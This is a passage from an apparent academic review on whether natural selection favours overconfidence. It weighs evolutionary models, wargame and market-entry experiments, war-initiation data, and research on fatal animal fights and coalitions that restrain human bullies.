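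McKay and Efferson had already raised the same difficulty for error management theory as a whole. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so any bold act counts as a bold belief. McKay and Efferson imagine George Clooney in a singles bar. He knows that 2% of women would welcome his approach, and he minds missing a chance so much that he would approach even if the figure were 1%. He therefore approaches every woman he meets, and 98% turn him down, yet he believes nothing false. Likewise, people cough more often than they need to because an unnecessary cough does less harm than an infection, and nobody would explain the extra coughing as a miscalculation by the body.

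It is hard to infer a belief from a choice. Suppose an entrepreneur starts a project that would earn 4 if it succeeded and lose 1 if it failed, and its true chance of success is 15%, so her expected loss is 0.25. She may have started it because she thinks the chance is 25%. She may know that it is 15% but think that failure would cost only 0.5, which would make the project worth starting at any chance above 11%. Or she may know all the figures and simply like to gamble. McKay and Efferson show that infinitely many combinations of beliefs about odds and stakes can lead to the same choice, so even someone who underestimates her chance of success will act boldly if she overestimates the prize enough.

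Selection can distort the value people put on a prize instead of their estimate of the odds. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* models groups whose members learn over many rounds to take either a helpful or a more selfish action. Those who learn to take the selfish action do better, so selection favours individuals who find it more rewarding than its true payoff warrants.

### Why a false belief might evolve anyway

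In *The evolution of error*, published in the same issue as Marshall and colleagues' article, Johnson and colleagues accept that someone who could estimate costs and probabilities accurately would not need false beliefs. A pedestrian can look twice before crossing because he has learned how bad an accident would be, without overestimating the number of cars. Johnson and colleagues argue that false beliefs evolve anyway because brains and natural selection both have limits.

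People seldom have reliable figures for odds and costs, and combining many such figures takes effort and introduces more errors. A built-in bias may use less energy than careful calculation and give a faster answer. Evolution also modifies existing traits, so strengthening an animal's confidence may be easier than building a new ability to weigh stakes. A better design may not evolve if each step towards it would lower fitness.

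Johnson and colleagues add that the overconfident actors in Johnson and Fowler's model decide as effectively as a rational actor with full information who adds a "risk premium" to every decision, while needing much less information. The model supports this only in part. In one version, every mistake about a rival is exactly 1 unit, so a rival who looks weaker by 0.5 is really either weaker by 1.5 or stronger by 0.5. The second case is 2.7 times as likely, because small differences in strength are more common than large ones. If everyone is overconfident, actors still claim the prize against such a rival and lose 0.33 on average by doing so. An actor who weighed the two cases correctly and knew how its rivals behave would earn about 0.60 in this population, compared with 0.52 for the residents, so it would invade.

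The claim holds up better when mistakes in judging strength follow a bell curve. Challenging a rival is then a worse choice the stronger it looks, so the best rule based on the apparent gap in strength is a single cut-off. Some level of overconfidence reproduces that cut-off exactly.

A fixed bias also works badly if the stakes change. The actor that multiplied its odds by four did as well as an accurate one when success meant gaining 4 and failure meant losing 1. If success at the next opportunity means gaining only 1 and failure still means losing 1, that actor will attempt it at a 25% chance of success and lose 0.5 on average, while an accurate actor will not attempt it.

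But biases may adjust to the stakes. Haselton and Nettle think that people learn which kinds of success are rewarded in their own society, so they may be overconfident about hunting in one culture and college in another. Fox (2024) describes a version of the theory in which people inherit the ability to adjust how much evidence they require, and learn from experience and culture which mistakes are worse. Both proposals weaken the argument from limited brains, because someone who can track the stakes this well already has much of what she needs to follow the correct rule without a false belief.

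McKay and Efferson agree that biased beliefs could evolve if some constraint prevented accurate ones, but they say the theory still needs to explain what that constraint is. Imperfect memory is one candidate. In *Optimal Illusion of Control and Related Perception Biases* (Gossner and Steiner, 2016), a person observes a fact correctly but cannot retain all the information until she has to act on it. Under some further conditions, her best way of perceiving the fact involves overconfidence, optimism and an illusion of control.

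A bias could help an investor whose memory is inaccurate. Suppose success again brings 4 and failure costs 1, and good projects have a 30% chance of success while bad ones have a 15% chance. She remembers each chance as 12 points too high or 12 points too low, equally often, and attempts a project only if she remembers its chance as above 20%. She remembers the good projects as 42% or 18%, so she misses half of them. She remembers the bad ones as 27% or 3%, so she attempts half of those. If she remembered every chance as 5 points higher still, she would attempt all the good projects and no more of the bad ones.

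She could get the same result by remembering without bias and attempting anything above 15%. Imperfect memory therefore favours a false belief only if she also cannot adjust her threshold.

The case that a false belief is useful in itself is stronger when other people respond to the belief. Easley and Ghosh find that people who update their beliefs wrongly do worse in a fixed environment, but may do better when a strategic party sets the terms with their bias in mind. The visibly optimistic firm gained in a similar way when its rival cut output. But the rival cared only about how much the firm would produce, so a realist who could credibly threaten to flood the market would have had the same effect. A false belief is most clearly useful in itself for persuasion, when lying is difficult.

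### Optimism that does not lead to action

All these arguments assume that an optimistic belief makes people act. Jefferson (*Born to be Biased?*, 2017) objects that such a belief often has no fixed connection with any action. An animal that thinks it sees a predator runs away, so a biologist can compare what it loses by running needlessly with what it loses by staying. A man who thinks he is unlikely to be mugged may be avoiding dangerous streets, or may walk down them because he feels safe. Unless researchers know which he will do, they cannot say whether his optimism encourages him to pursue valuable goals when he has little to lose by trying. His optimism may also result from the action, if he feels safe because he has already decided to take precautions.

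People tend to underestimate their risk of illness, which seems to contradict a theory that predicts they will exaggerate threats. Haselton and Nettle reply that people are being optimistic about their own efforts to stay healthy. Jefferson cites Kim and Niederdeppe's study of an influenza outbreak at a college, in which unrealistically optimistic people were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. An earlier study of HIV-positive men found that unrealistic optimism about AIDS went with healthier behavior. Jefferson notes problems with how that study measured optimism, but accepts that the evidence on health is not entirely conclusive.

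Optimism can also increase the loss from failure. A founder who is sure that her business will succeed keeps putting in time and money, and the confidence that helped her start may keep her from stopping. Suppose the chance of success is 30% and success would bring a net gain of 4. Starting is worthwhile if failure would bring a loss of 1. If the possible loss grows to 3 while the gain stays at 4, the venture needs a 3/7 (43%) chance of success to break even, and its expected payoff is −0.9.

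Jefferson's last objection is that the things that make people more or less optimistic have little to do with the costs and benefits of acting. People become less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their predictions, and more optimistic when they can easily picture a typical victim who is unlike them. As Jefferson points out, the effect of having to justify a prediction also suggests that people already had a more realistic estimate available. This counts against the claim that false beliefs evolved because accurate ones were unavailable.

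These objections are weaker against Johnson and Fowler's model, where confidence leads directly to a claim on the prize. Jefferson also allows that a bias could be harmful in some areas but beneficial on average, or could have evolved when goals were more immediate than a college degree. But the second defence is as hard to test as Johnson and Fowler's similar appeal to the past.

There is a strong case that selection favours bold behaviour when the gain from success is much larger than the loss from failure, but it requires only ordinary expected-value reasoning. The case that selection favours false beliefs is weaker, because it depends on either a limit that makes accurate decisions impossible or an audience that responds to the belief itself. Such limits may well exist, but that does not show that they produce optimism, since a brain that takes shortcuts could err in either direction.

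People who act as if their odds were better than they are do not necessarily believe that they are. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, reviews models that produce optimistic or pessimistic behavior without assuming anything about beliefs. If conditions change from one generation to the next, selection can favor acting as if times were bad, because bad times affect long-term survival most. If conditions differ from place to place and persist for generations, selection can favor acting as if times were good. An animal that follows either rule may seem irrational in a laboratory where conditions never change.

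A better test would give people with accurate beliefs a reason to act differently from people with biased ones. McKay and Efferson explain why a promising experiment by Wilke and Barrett fell short. Participants predicted hits and misses in a sequence as random as coin tosses, and earned the same amount for every correct guess. They guessed as if hits came in streaks. But every way of guessing paid equally well on average, so someone who knew the sequence was random could have guessed the same way.

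An experimenter could test error management by raising the reward for success while also paying people to estimate their chances accurately. The higher reward should lead people to make more attempts, but it should raise their estimates only if selection shaped beliefs. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli offers a model in which the estimates might rise, because the value of a belief affects how a person forms it. If this model is right, belief and behavior would be harder to separate than is assumed in the other arguments.

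### Correcting the belief

If selection favours only bold behaviour, telling someone the true odds may not make him cautious. Suppose a general thinks he has a 60% chance of winning, and an adviser convinces him that it is 30%. He would gain 4 by winning and lose 1 by losing. If he attacks only when he thinks he will probably win, he will call off the attack. If he weighs the stakes, he will still attack, because attacking gives him an expected gain whenever his chance of winning is above 20%.

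Correcting his view of the harm could have more effect. If the adviser showed him that the harm from defeat would be 8 instead of 1, his threshold would rise to 67%, and even his original estimate would no longer justify an attack.

Selection may also undo the effect of a correction that works. A bear in the overconfident population that learned her true strength but still fought only rivals who looked weaker would gain less than the others, and bolder bears would replace her. If she also became willing to challenge any rival who looked less than 1 unit stronger, she would gain as much as they do. She could then keep her accurate view, but the number of fights would not fall.

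## What wargames, laboratory studies and war records show

A full test of the models would record how strong people think they are, whether they attack, and whether attacking leaves them better off. Most studies cover only one or two of these. Confident people tend to choose more aggressive options, but it is much less clear that their confidence causes this or benefits them.

### A wargame over diamonds

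Johnson, McDermott and colleagues came closest to a full test in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). They put 200 players into pairs, and the two players in each pair led countries that disputed a diamond deposit. A game lasted six rounds, and either side could go to war. Players also predicted how they would rank among all 200. The researchers had complete data for 186 players.

Players predicted an average rank of 72. Ranks from 1 to 200 average 100.5, so accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Men predicted 57 on average and women 94, so most of the overconfidence came from the men.

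Players who attacked had predicted better ranks for themselves than players who did not (p = 0.049). If confidence and attacking were unrelated, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one study in twenty, so the result only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference was not significant among men alone or among women alone.

That matters because men both predicted better ranks and attacked more often. If 30% of men and 10% of women attacked, whatever rank they expected, and there were equal numbers of each, three-quarters of the attackers would be men. With the average predictions above, attackers would predict a rank of about 66 and the rest about 78, even though confidence had no effect on anyone's decision to attack. The smaller samples also make a real effect within each sex harder to detect, so the experiment doesn't settle whether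 confidence makes people more likely to attack.

Players who predicted higher ranks for themselves tended to finish slightly lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.16) and accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ranks. This is the only experiment here that measured confidence, attacks and results together, and it shows no sign that confidence helped. However, the researchers chose the rewards and the losses from fighting, and in Johnson and Fowler's model the ratio between those two decides whether overconfidence helps.

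The team also measured testosterone, which might explain why men were more confident. It did not predict expectations within either sex, so the study could not separate its effect from that of other differences between men and women. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* reports a later, large trial that randomly gave men testosterone or a placebo and found no detectable effect on their risk aversion or willingness to compete. A single-dose trial cannot rule out effects that begin before birth. Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016), in *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio*, looked for those using the relative length of two fingers, a rough marker of testosterone in the womb. Men whose fingers suggested high exposure were more overconfident about a reasoning test when it was unpaid, but less overconfident when they earned money for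 it.

### Confidence in a crisis

Players in a wargame may attack because they want to win the game, so Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) ran a study without an opponent, reported in *Dead Certain*. They asked 130 men at a Californian university what they would do as US president in three imaginary crises: a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban in Afghanistan and a socialist government in Latin America that had seized American companies. In each crisis, the men chose whether to give way, negotiate or use force, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed.

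The men negotiated in 56% of cases, used force in 34% and gave way in 10%. Those who chose more aggressive options were more confident that their choices would work, with a correlation of 0.19, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The correlation was positive in all three crises, though not statistically significant in the hijacking. Conservative views predicted aggression more strongly, with a correlation of 0.31, but confidence still predicted it after the researchers controlled for ideology.

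The men also filled in a questionnaire on how optimistic they were in everyday life. Aggression was linked to confidence in the particular plan but not detectably to general optimism, which is some reason to distinguish overconfidence from optimism bias.

None of this shows that the aggressive men were overconfident. Nobody knows whether storming the airliner would have worked, so a man who gave it eight out of ten may have been right. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that overconfidence is more likely among the most confident.

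A careful decision-maker would also want better odds before attacking than before negotiating, because a failed attack usually does more harm, so attackers would be more confident even without bias. The researchers reject this explanation, partly because Republicans were more confident than Democrats in nearly every comparison between men who had chosen the same option. But none of those differences was significant, and they concern why the parties differed, not why attackers were more confident than negotiators.

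The men rated their confidence after they had chosen, so some may have grown more confident by justifying their decision to themselves. The researchers reply that this would raise confidence in any choice, not especially in attacks. But someone who has just ordered bombing has more to justify than someone who has proposed a ceasefire. An experiment that raised the confidence of randomly selected participants before they chose would show whether confidence makes people more likely to attack.

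### Entering crowded markets

Most new businesses fail within a few years, and one explanation is that founders overrate themselves. Camerer and Lovallo tested this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) with a game in which groups of 12 to 16 people repeatedly decided whether to enter a market.

Each market had room for a fixed number of successful entrants. If the capacity was four, the top four entrants received $20, $15, $10 and $5, and the other entrants lost $10 each. People who stayed out neither gained nor lost. With seven entrants the group gained $20 in total, and with nine it gained nothing.

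Chance decided the ranking in half of the rounds, and skill at puzzles or at a quiz on sports and current events decided it in the rest. The participants did not learn their ranks until the end. Someone who liked to gamble or felt lucky would enter too often in both kinds of round, so any extra entry in the skill rounds points to overconfidence.

Entrants as a group gained $16.87 per round when chance decided the ranking, and lost $1.56 when skill did. Since each surplus entrant loses $10, the difference amounts to nearly two additional entrants per round. The participants also predicted how many people would enter. Many entered even though they expected the average entrant to do badly, so they had not simply overlooked the competition.

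The effect was much larger among people who had volunteered after hearing that the game would reward knowledge of sports and current events. They lost an average of $13.13 per skill round but gained an average of $13.96 per chance round. They seem to have forgotten that the others had volunteered for the same reason. A good cook who opens a restaurant can make the same mistake by forgetting that most of her competitors will be good cooks too.

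These losses are small for each entrant, since a loss of $1.56 shared among several people leaves each of them almost as well off as those who stayed out. If real markets resembled the average skill round, selection against overconfident founders would be weak.

The result may not be robust. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, 2019) repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. Entrants gained $29.27 per round when chance decided the ranking and $26.15 when skill did, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The evidence of a difference was a little stronger when the researchers left out two sessions that were hard to compare, but telling people in advance that skill would matter did not widen the gap. Women who were told this entered less often, which was sensible because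 they did worse than the men on the sports quiz. In a second experiment, which used addition problems, skill again made no difference to entry.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding does not carry over to mixed-sex groups. But sex may not be the whole explanation, since the men in their first experiment did not respond to the skill rounds significantly more than the women did. An all-male group in New Zealand might also have failed to reproduce the result.

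Difficulty may matter more. Moore and Cain (2007) found that people enter contests too readily when the task is easy and stay out when it is hard. This fits the quiz on Amazonian plants, and it suggests that founders of technically difficult businesses may not overrate their chances against one another.

### Are positive illusions real?

The dispute over positive illusions is partly about how to interpret survey answers. Even when people compare themselves with the median instead of the mean, they can reasonably rank themselves above others.

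Suppose a student expects everyone in the class, including himself, to score 70% on a test, and then learns that he scored 90%. As the textbook chapter *Overconfidence* explains, he should conclude that the test was easier than he expected and that he had a good day. He should raise his estimate for the others, but not all the way to 90%, so he now reasonably believes, given what he knows, that he did better than they did.

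Benoît and Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that most of a population can reasonably believe itself above average. Suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, and the other half are bad, with a 50% chance of crashing each year. After one year, 75% of drivers have a clean record. Two-thirds of those are good drivers, so anyone with a clean record can correctly say that he is probably in the better half. If asked which half they belonged to, 75% of drivers would say the top half, even though nobody had reasoned badly.

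Sensible reasoning can make most people think they are probably above average, but it cannot push the average estimate above the truth if people start with a correct picture of the population. In the example, the 75% of drivers with clean records each estimate a 67% chance of being good, and the drivers who crashed estimate a zero chance, so the average estimate is 0.75 × 67% = 50%, which is correct.

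The wargame's average prediction of 72 is therefore harder to explain away than a survey in which most people call themselves good leaders. But it could still be partly a result of asking for a single prediction. A player might think he has a 60% chance of coming 40th and a 40% chance of coming 190th. His expected rank is then 100, but he may well answer 40, the likelier of the two. Asking players for the probability of finishing in each quarter of the ranking would show whether this happened.

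Other evidence of overconfidence does not depend on people comparing themselves with others. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study in which finance chiefs at large American companies gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's return on the US stock market. The ranges contained the actual return only 33% of the time, even though the finance chiefs were experts judging a quantity central to their work. However, their error was overprecision, which is too much certainty in one's own judgment, and it may also make someone too sure that he would lose a fight.

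Neyse and colleagues found that people also overestimated their scores on the reasoning test. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared four populations and found systematic differences that depended on the subject, how well people knew the task and whether they were paid. Overconfidence thus seems to occur only in some settings. In Johnson and Fowler's model, by contrast, actors add the same amount to their estimate of their own strength in every contest, which simplifies the mathematics but describes people poorly.

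### How often do states that start wars lose?

Historians who blame wars on overconfidence often point out that the attacker lost. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, counted how often this happens. They combined two databases, Correlates of War and Militarized Interstate Disputes, which together cover 79 wars between states from 1823 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The databases sometimes record different outcomes for the same war, so the table shows the average of the two.

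| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (also included in the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

It can be hard to decide who started a war. One database lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War, because it counts the side that took the first military action of any kind. Lindley and Schildkraut mostly count the side that wanted to change the status quo, which in that case was Germany. They also tried four other combinations of definitions, and initiators won less often after 1900 in all of them, though the size of the drop varied.

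Initiators' win rate has fallen since 1945 partly because more wars have ended without a clear winner. In their paper on the war simulation, Johnson and colleagues write that initiators have lost most wars since 1945, which is true only if draws count as defeats. Among the wars since 1945 that had a clear winner, initiators won 8 of 17 according to one database and 7 of 16 according to the other. Before 1901 they won nearly four in five. Initiators' odds seem to have fallen to roughly even, but the evidence since 1945 comes from fewer than twenty decisive wars.

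Great powers may be an exception. Lindley and Schildkraut cite a study by Wang and Ray of great-power wars since 1495, in which initiators won just over half the wars in each of the first three centuries, 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth. But Lebow (2025) reports in *Why Nations Still Fight* that initiators in his earlier study of wars since 1648, which covered rising as well as great powers, won about half their wars and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter.

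### Why a lost war may not show overconfidence

When a state loses a war it started, Lindley and Schildkraut treat the defeat as evidence that it miscalculated. They defend this as a working assumption, since states presumably want to win the wars they start, but they also describe exceptions. Many historians think Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that Egypt could not win militarily. He hoped the war would create enough international pressure to recover the territory Egypt had lost in 1967. A leader may also start a war to rally voters, or because he expects the alternative to be worse than a probable defeat.

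Even a leader who wants to win may be right to accept poor odds, if the gain from victory would be much larger than the loss from defeat. A state that attacked every time its chance of winning was 40% would lose most of its wars even though it judged its odds correctly, so it would be taking risks rather than being overconfident.

Studying only the wars that happened can also make generals seem overconfident when, as a group, they are unbiased. Suppose that many states each have a true 45% chance of beating a neighbor, but half of their generals estimate it at 55% and the other half at 35%. These errors cancel out on average, but if states attack only when they expect to win, every state that attacks has overestimated its chances.

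Lebow examined 88 wars and interventions since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Leaders often ignored necessary information they already had, and many made no serious estimate of the costs. This is better evidence than a win rate because it concerns what leaders believed and how they decided. His category of miscalculation is broad, however. It includes misjudging an enemy's resolve and failing to plan beyond the opening attack, so it mixes overconfidence with optimism bias and carelessness. Lebow notes that miscalculation can also prevent wars, when leaders overrate an enemy, and that he does not study those cases, so his data would not include the generals in the last example who thought they had a 35% chance.

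Relative strength also predicts who wins less well than one might expect. Lindley and Schildkraut estimated strength from military spending, troops, industry and population. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62% of the time. The rest won about half the time or slightly less, and those with a modest advantage did worse than those weaker than their targets. Either the measure misses much of what wins wars, or wars are hard to predict even with good information. In both cases, honest mistakes would be common even without a bias towards confidence.

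Unlike the states in the simulation, real states seem to respond to the results of their own wars. *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences* (Nevin, 1996) examined wars from 1495 to 1990 and found that countries started a larger share of their wars after a series of victories and a smaller share after a series of defeats. They also waited longer to start another war after losing. This could reflect learning or just strength, since a country that keeps winning is probably strong and a defeated one may need years to rebuild its army.

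### Does boldness pay?

War records would provide little evidence about the models even if every initiator's beliefs were known. In the worked example of Johnson and Fowler's model, the overconfident newcomer won 53% of its fights and an unbiased actor won 50%, a difference too small to detect in a sample of 79 wars. Much of the newcomer's success came from prizes it took without a fight.

A database of wars leaves out gains made without fighting. Germany gained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938 without a war because Britain and France gave way. The database includes only the war that began a year later, which Germany lost. A fair test would have to count successful threats and opportunities that cautious states passed up, as well as wars. It would also need an estimate of each state's confidence made before anyone knew the outcome.

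When Johnson and colleagues published their simulation in 2011, they said that whether overconfidence brings advantages in international conflict was untested. They used a model because nobody can experiment on real states. Experiments on people have not settled the question either. The men who answered questions about imaginary crises neither gained nor lost anything by their choices. The market game did measure earnings, which fell in the skill rounds because more players entered. The results most favorable to overconfidence come from the status experiments, in which groups looked up to overconfident members, but these experiments did not involve conflict between groups.

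The evidence is even less direct for the claim about human evolution, which requires that people who overrated themselves once had more surviving children than people who did not. None of these experiments measured that, and games that students play for a few dollars could not show it. The most direct evidence would come from small societies where people still fight over land or marriage partners. Researchers would have to ask people how they expected to fare in a fight, record who fought and who backed down, and follow their families for decades.

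## When caution wins: lethal losses, coalitions and harm that stays with the reckless

The models in which overconfidence spreads also contain conditions under which it fails:

| Condition | Model | What does better |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is worth less than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight (low r/c) | Johnson and Fowler's contest, with errors of varying size | Underconfidence |
| States attack even when they think they will probably lose (low w) | War simulation | Underconfidence |
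| War destroys a large share of each side's resources (high q) | War simulation | Lower confidence |
| Fights are frequent and always expose bluffers | Bluffing on a network | Little or no overconfidence |
| Rivals cannot see an actor's beliefs | Two competing firms | Accurate beliefs |

These results do not all favor timidity. An actor with accurate beliefs may still be bold if the prize is large enough.

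### A future worth protecting

In Johnson and Fowler's contest, losing does the loser a fixed amount of harm, and it goes on to compete for the next prize. A loser who dies also misses everything it would have gained later, so the risk of death should matter most to those with the most left to gain.

Enquist and Leimar analyzed such fights in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990). In their model, two animals gradually learn which of them is stronger as they fight, and the fight ends when one gives up or dies. An important influence on the outcome is the value of the prize compared with the value of the future. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, state the condition as a formula. If V is the value of the prize, F the value of the future and g the genetic relatedness of the rivals, fatal fighting can evolve when

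F/V < 1 − g.

Strangers may therefore fight to the death over a prize worth more than the rest of their lives. Full brothers, who share half their genes, would do so only if the prize were worth more than twice that.

A simpler rule shows how overconfidence can lead an animal into such a fight by mistake. Suppose the animal wins with probability p, and dies with probability d if it loses. Fighting is worthwhile if

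pV > (1 − p)dF.

If V is 1, d is 0.1 and p is 0.4, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.06F, so fighting is worthwhile only if F is below 6.7. An overconfident animal that puts its chance of winning at 60% will fight as long as F is below 15. If its future is worth 10, it expects to gain 0.2 by fighting but loses 0.2 on average.

An animal that kept fighting at these odds until it died would also win 6.7 prizes on average, because it would win an average of 0.4 prizes per fight and die in 6% of fights (0.4/0.06 ≈ 6.7). Fighting is therefore a mistake only for an animal that could expect to gain more in future by some other means than by continuing to fight at these odds.

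An animal can make the same mistake without overrating its strength. If it knows its chance of winning is 40% but thinks only 4% of losers die, it will fight whenever F is below 16.7. This is optimism bias, and selection often favors the opposite error when an animal's life is at stake. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson and colleagues cite a model of feeding near predators in which animals that overestimated the danger died less often than those that judged it accurately.

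Evidence from animals fits this account well. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over the webs of females, which are hard to find. Leimar and McNamara report that a version of Enquist and Leimar's approach matches data on these fights, including whether they end in death or retreat. Among fig wasps, males injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig. Fights are also more dangerous when the rivals can't leave. Males of *Steinernema longicaudum*, a worm that breeds inside a dead insect, sometimes kill each other. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* lists confinement with the prize among the conditions that favor such fights.

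Animals should fight more cautiously when they have better alternatives to winning, and in simulations they do. In *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, fights became shorter and less damaging when animals had a better chance of breeding without winning. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, animals of every rank fought less when a smaller share of their reproduction was open to contest.

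Leimar and McNamara conclude that animals avoid dangerous fighting more because they value their future than because opponents would retaliate, which was Maynard Smith and Price's explanation. A threat can deter a rival only if the rival has something to lose, and retreating leaves a young honeybee queen with almost nothing. The same is true of any contest in which coming second is hardly better than dying.

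### Coalitions against aggressors

A strong fighter with a long future may still gain by bullying weaker neighbors one at a time, unless they unite against him. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that hunter-gatherers are as ambitious for rank as other apes, but that their bands stay roughly equal because the weaker members act together to keep anyone from dominating.

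*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists the methods such groups use, from criticism and ridicule to desertion, removal and assassination. According to Boehm, these methods depend on language, because much bullying happens out of sight and the band has to hear about it and agree on what happened. They also work best if the band is unanimous. If a bare majority turns on a bully, his friends may defend him and split the group. Weapons help too, since a weak man with a spear can kill a strong one from a distance.

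Boehm (2014), in *The moral consequences of social selection*, surveyed 50 foraging societies of a kind he thinks was common before farming to find out how often groups go as far as killing. Records from 24 of them mention such killings. Of the 45 reports in the survey, 21 are for intimidating the group and two are for theft and cheating, while seven do not specify an offense.

These numbers support Boehm less than they seem to. In 11 of the 21 reports of intimidation, the offense was malicious sorcery, and an accused sorcerer need not have been violent. Only ten reports clearly concern repeated murder, tyranny or psychotic aggression. The survey also counts societies, not killings, so it cannot show how dangerous it was to be a bully. Boehm expects that a record covering 10,000 years instead of about a century would show every such society killing bullies, but nobody can check that.

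Coalitions sometimes help the strong instead of restraining them. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) examined 13 severe attacks by groups of chimpanzees on males of their own community. The alpha male was an attacker in six cases and a victim in three. The leader of the attack always ended up as alpha, whether or not he had been alpha before. Most of the others supported whoever was winning. Similarly, the states in the war simulation ganged up on their weakest neighbor instead of the most dangerous one.

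Human executioners can agree on a victim in advance. Often they send one of his own relatives to ambush him, which makes revenge less likely. Wrangham argues that this ability to conspire turned coalitions against bullies. But a coalition that can safely kill its strongest member can also kill anyone else. Wrangham thinks that such alliances went on to punish nonconformists, so people had to fear being different as well as being violent.

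### Did executions make humans less aggressive?

If bands killed enough violent men over a long enough time, human nature might have changed. This is the execution hypothesis. Wrangham dates the start of this process to about 300,000 years ago, when he thinks language had become good enough for weaker men to plan to kill a stronger one.

Suppose a bully who survives has 50% more children than other men. Selection then turns against bullying only if coalitions kill more than a third of bullies before they have any children, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If the bully's advantage is only 10%, killing a little over 9% is enough. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much bullies gained and how often they died for it, and neither is known for early humans.

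Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, relies instead on fossils, which he takes as a sign that early humans were becoming less aggressive. The earliest known members of our species, who lived in Morocco about 315,000 years ago, had shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brows than their ancestors. Domesticated mammals differ from their wild relatives in some of the same ways. When the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes solely for tameness, they developed other features of domesticated animals.

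He also compares nine explanations for this change and finds that most of them don't account for what would have stopped a man strong enough to defeat everyone else from taking food and mates by force. Such a man could have ignored women's preference for gentle men, for example, or hunters' avoidance of violent partners. An alliance that could kill him would have been able to stop him. Del Savio and Mameli suggest that ostracism would have been enough, but Wrangham replies that nobody has shown it can work without the threat of death.

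The fossil evidence faces several objections. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, argue that domesticated animals changed mainly because captivity disrupted how they had reproduced in the wild. If so, a short face does not indicate a mild temper. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, accept that humans changed but think selection favored emotional control rather than lower aggression. About 5% of both Neanderthal and early modern human skulls show injuries, but these do not settle the matter because hunting accidents may have caused many of them.

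The comparison with apes has also become less convincing. Wrangham regards bonobos as a parallel case, in which coalitions of females made males less aggressive. But *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* found no overall difference in rates of aggression between 9 groups of chimpanzees and 13 groups of bonobos.

Wrangham acknowledges that nobody has fully modeled when weaker males would benefit from killing an alpha. The order of events is also uncertain. His hypothesis requires sophisticated language to have developed before aggression declined, while other researchers think people had to become more tolerant of one another before such language could develop.

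There is good evidence that some human groups restrain bullies and sometimes kill them, but much less evidence that this changed human nature. Even if it did, it need not have affected overconfidence. Wrangham argues that executions reduced reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or insult. He does not think they reduced proactive aggression, which is planned, because the executioners relied on it themselves. A man who kept his temper but overrated his army could therefore have done well in such a society.

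### Who bears the loss

Recklessness can also harm the reckless, but this favors caution only if the cautious are hurt less. Suppose there are 50 bold actors and 50 cautious ones. If a disaster kills half of the bold, 25 of them remain alongside 50 cautious actors, and the cautious share rises from one-half to two-thirds. If the disaster kills half of everyone, twice as many die, but 25 of each type remain and the cautious share is still one-half.

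Only the ratio between the two survival rates matters. If half of the bold and 70% of the cautious survive, the cautious share rises from 50% to 58%. If the bold have used their earlier gains to protect themselves and survive more often than the cautious, the disaster raises their share instead.

For caution to win, disasters that strike only the bold must also happen often enough. Suppose that bold actors leave 10% more successors than cautious ones in every generation. The ratio of bold to cautious actors then doubles in a little over seven generations. A disaster that kills half of the bold every seven generations will slowly eliminate them, but one every eight generations will not. If disasters kill the same share of both types, the bold take over no matter how often disasters happen.

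A disaster may also come too late to help cautious rivals. In the earlier example of winner-take-all contests among six players, gamblers rose from 1% of the population to 99% in seven generations. A disaster that killed half of the gamblers after four generations would reduce their share from 52% to 35%. After seven generations, the same disaster would reduce their share only from 99% to 98%. Once a single state has conquered the whole map, no cautious rivals are left to benefit from a disaster. Caution could then return only if the survivor changed its behavior or a new, cautious actor appeared.

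For the same reason, a danger to everyone does not by itself make individuals careful. If aggression threatens the whole species, it threatens peaceful animals as much as violent ones, and the violent ones keep whatever they win in the meantime. This counts against the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's argument that animals limit their aggression so as not to endanger the survival of their species.

Shared harm can favor caution if it destroys one group and spares others. Suppose two villages have 100 people each, with 80 bold people in one and 20 in the other. If recklessness wipes out the bolder village, the overall share of bold people falls from 50% to 20%. Wrangham doubts that this process did much to tame humans, because groups seldom died out and people often moved between them. A bold newcomer could settle in a cautious village and prosper there. War between groups may not have favored gentler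 ones either. Wrangham cites studies showing that societies with more wars also tend to have more violence among their own members.

An actor may avoid harming both itself and its rival if it has a stake in the rival's survival. Cronin and Monnin studied this in the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*. When a colony loses its queen, it may raise several sister queens to replace her, but only one survives. The workers kill a younger queen who gives way to the first-born, so she might be expected to fight.

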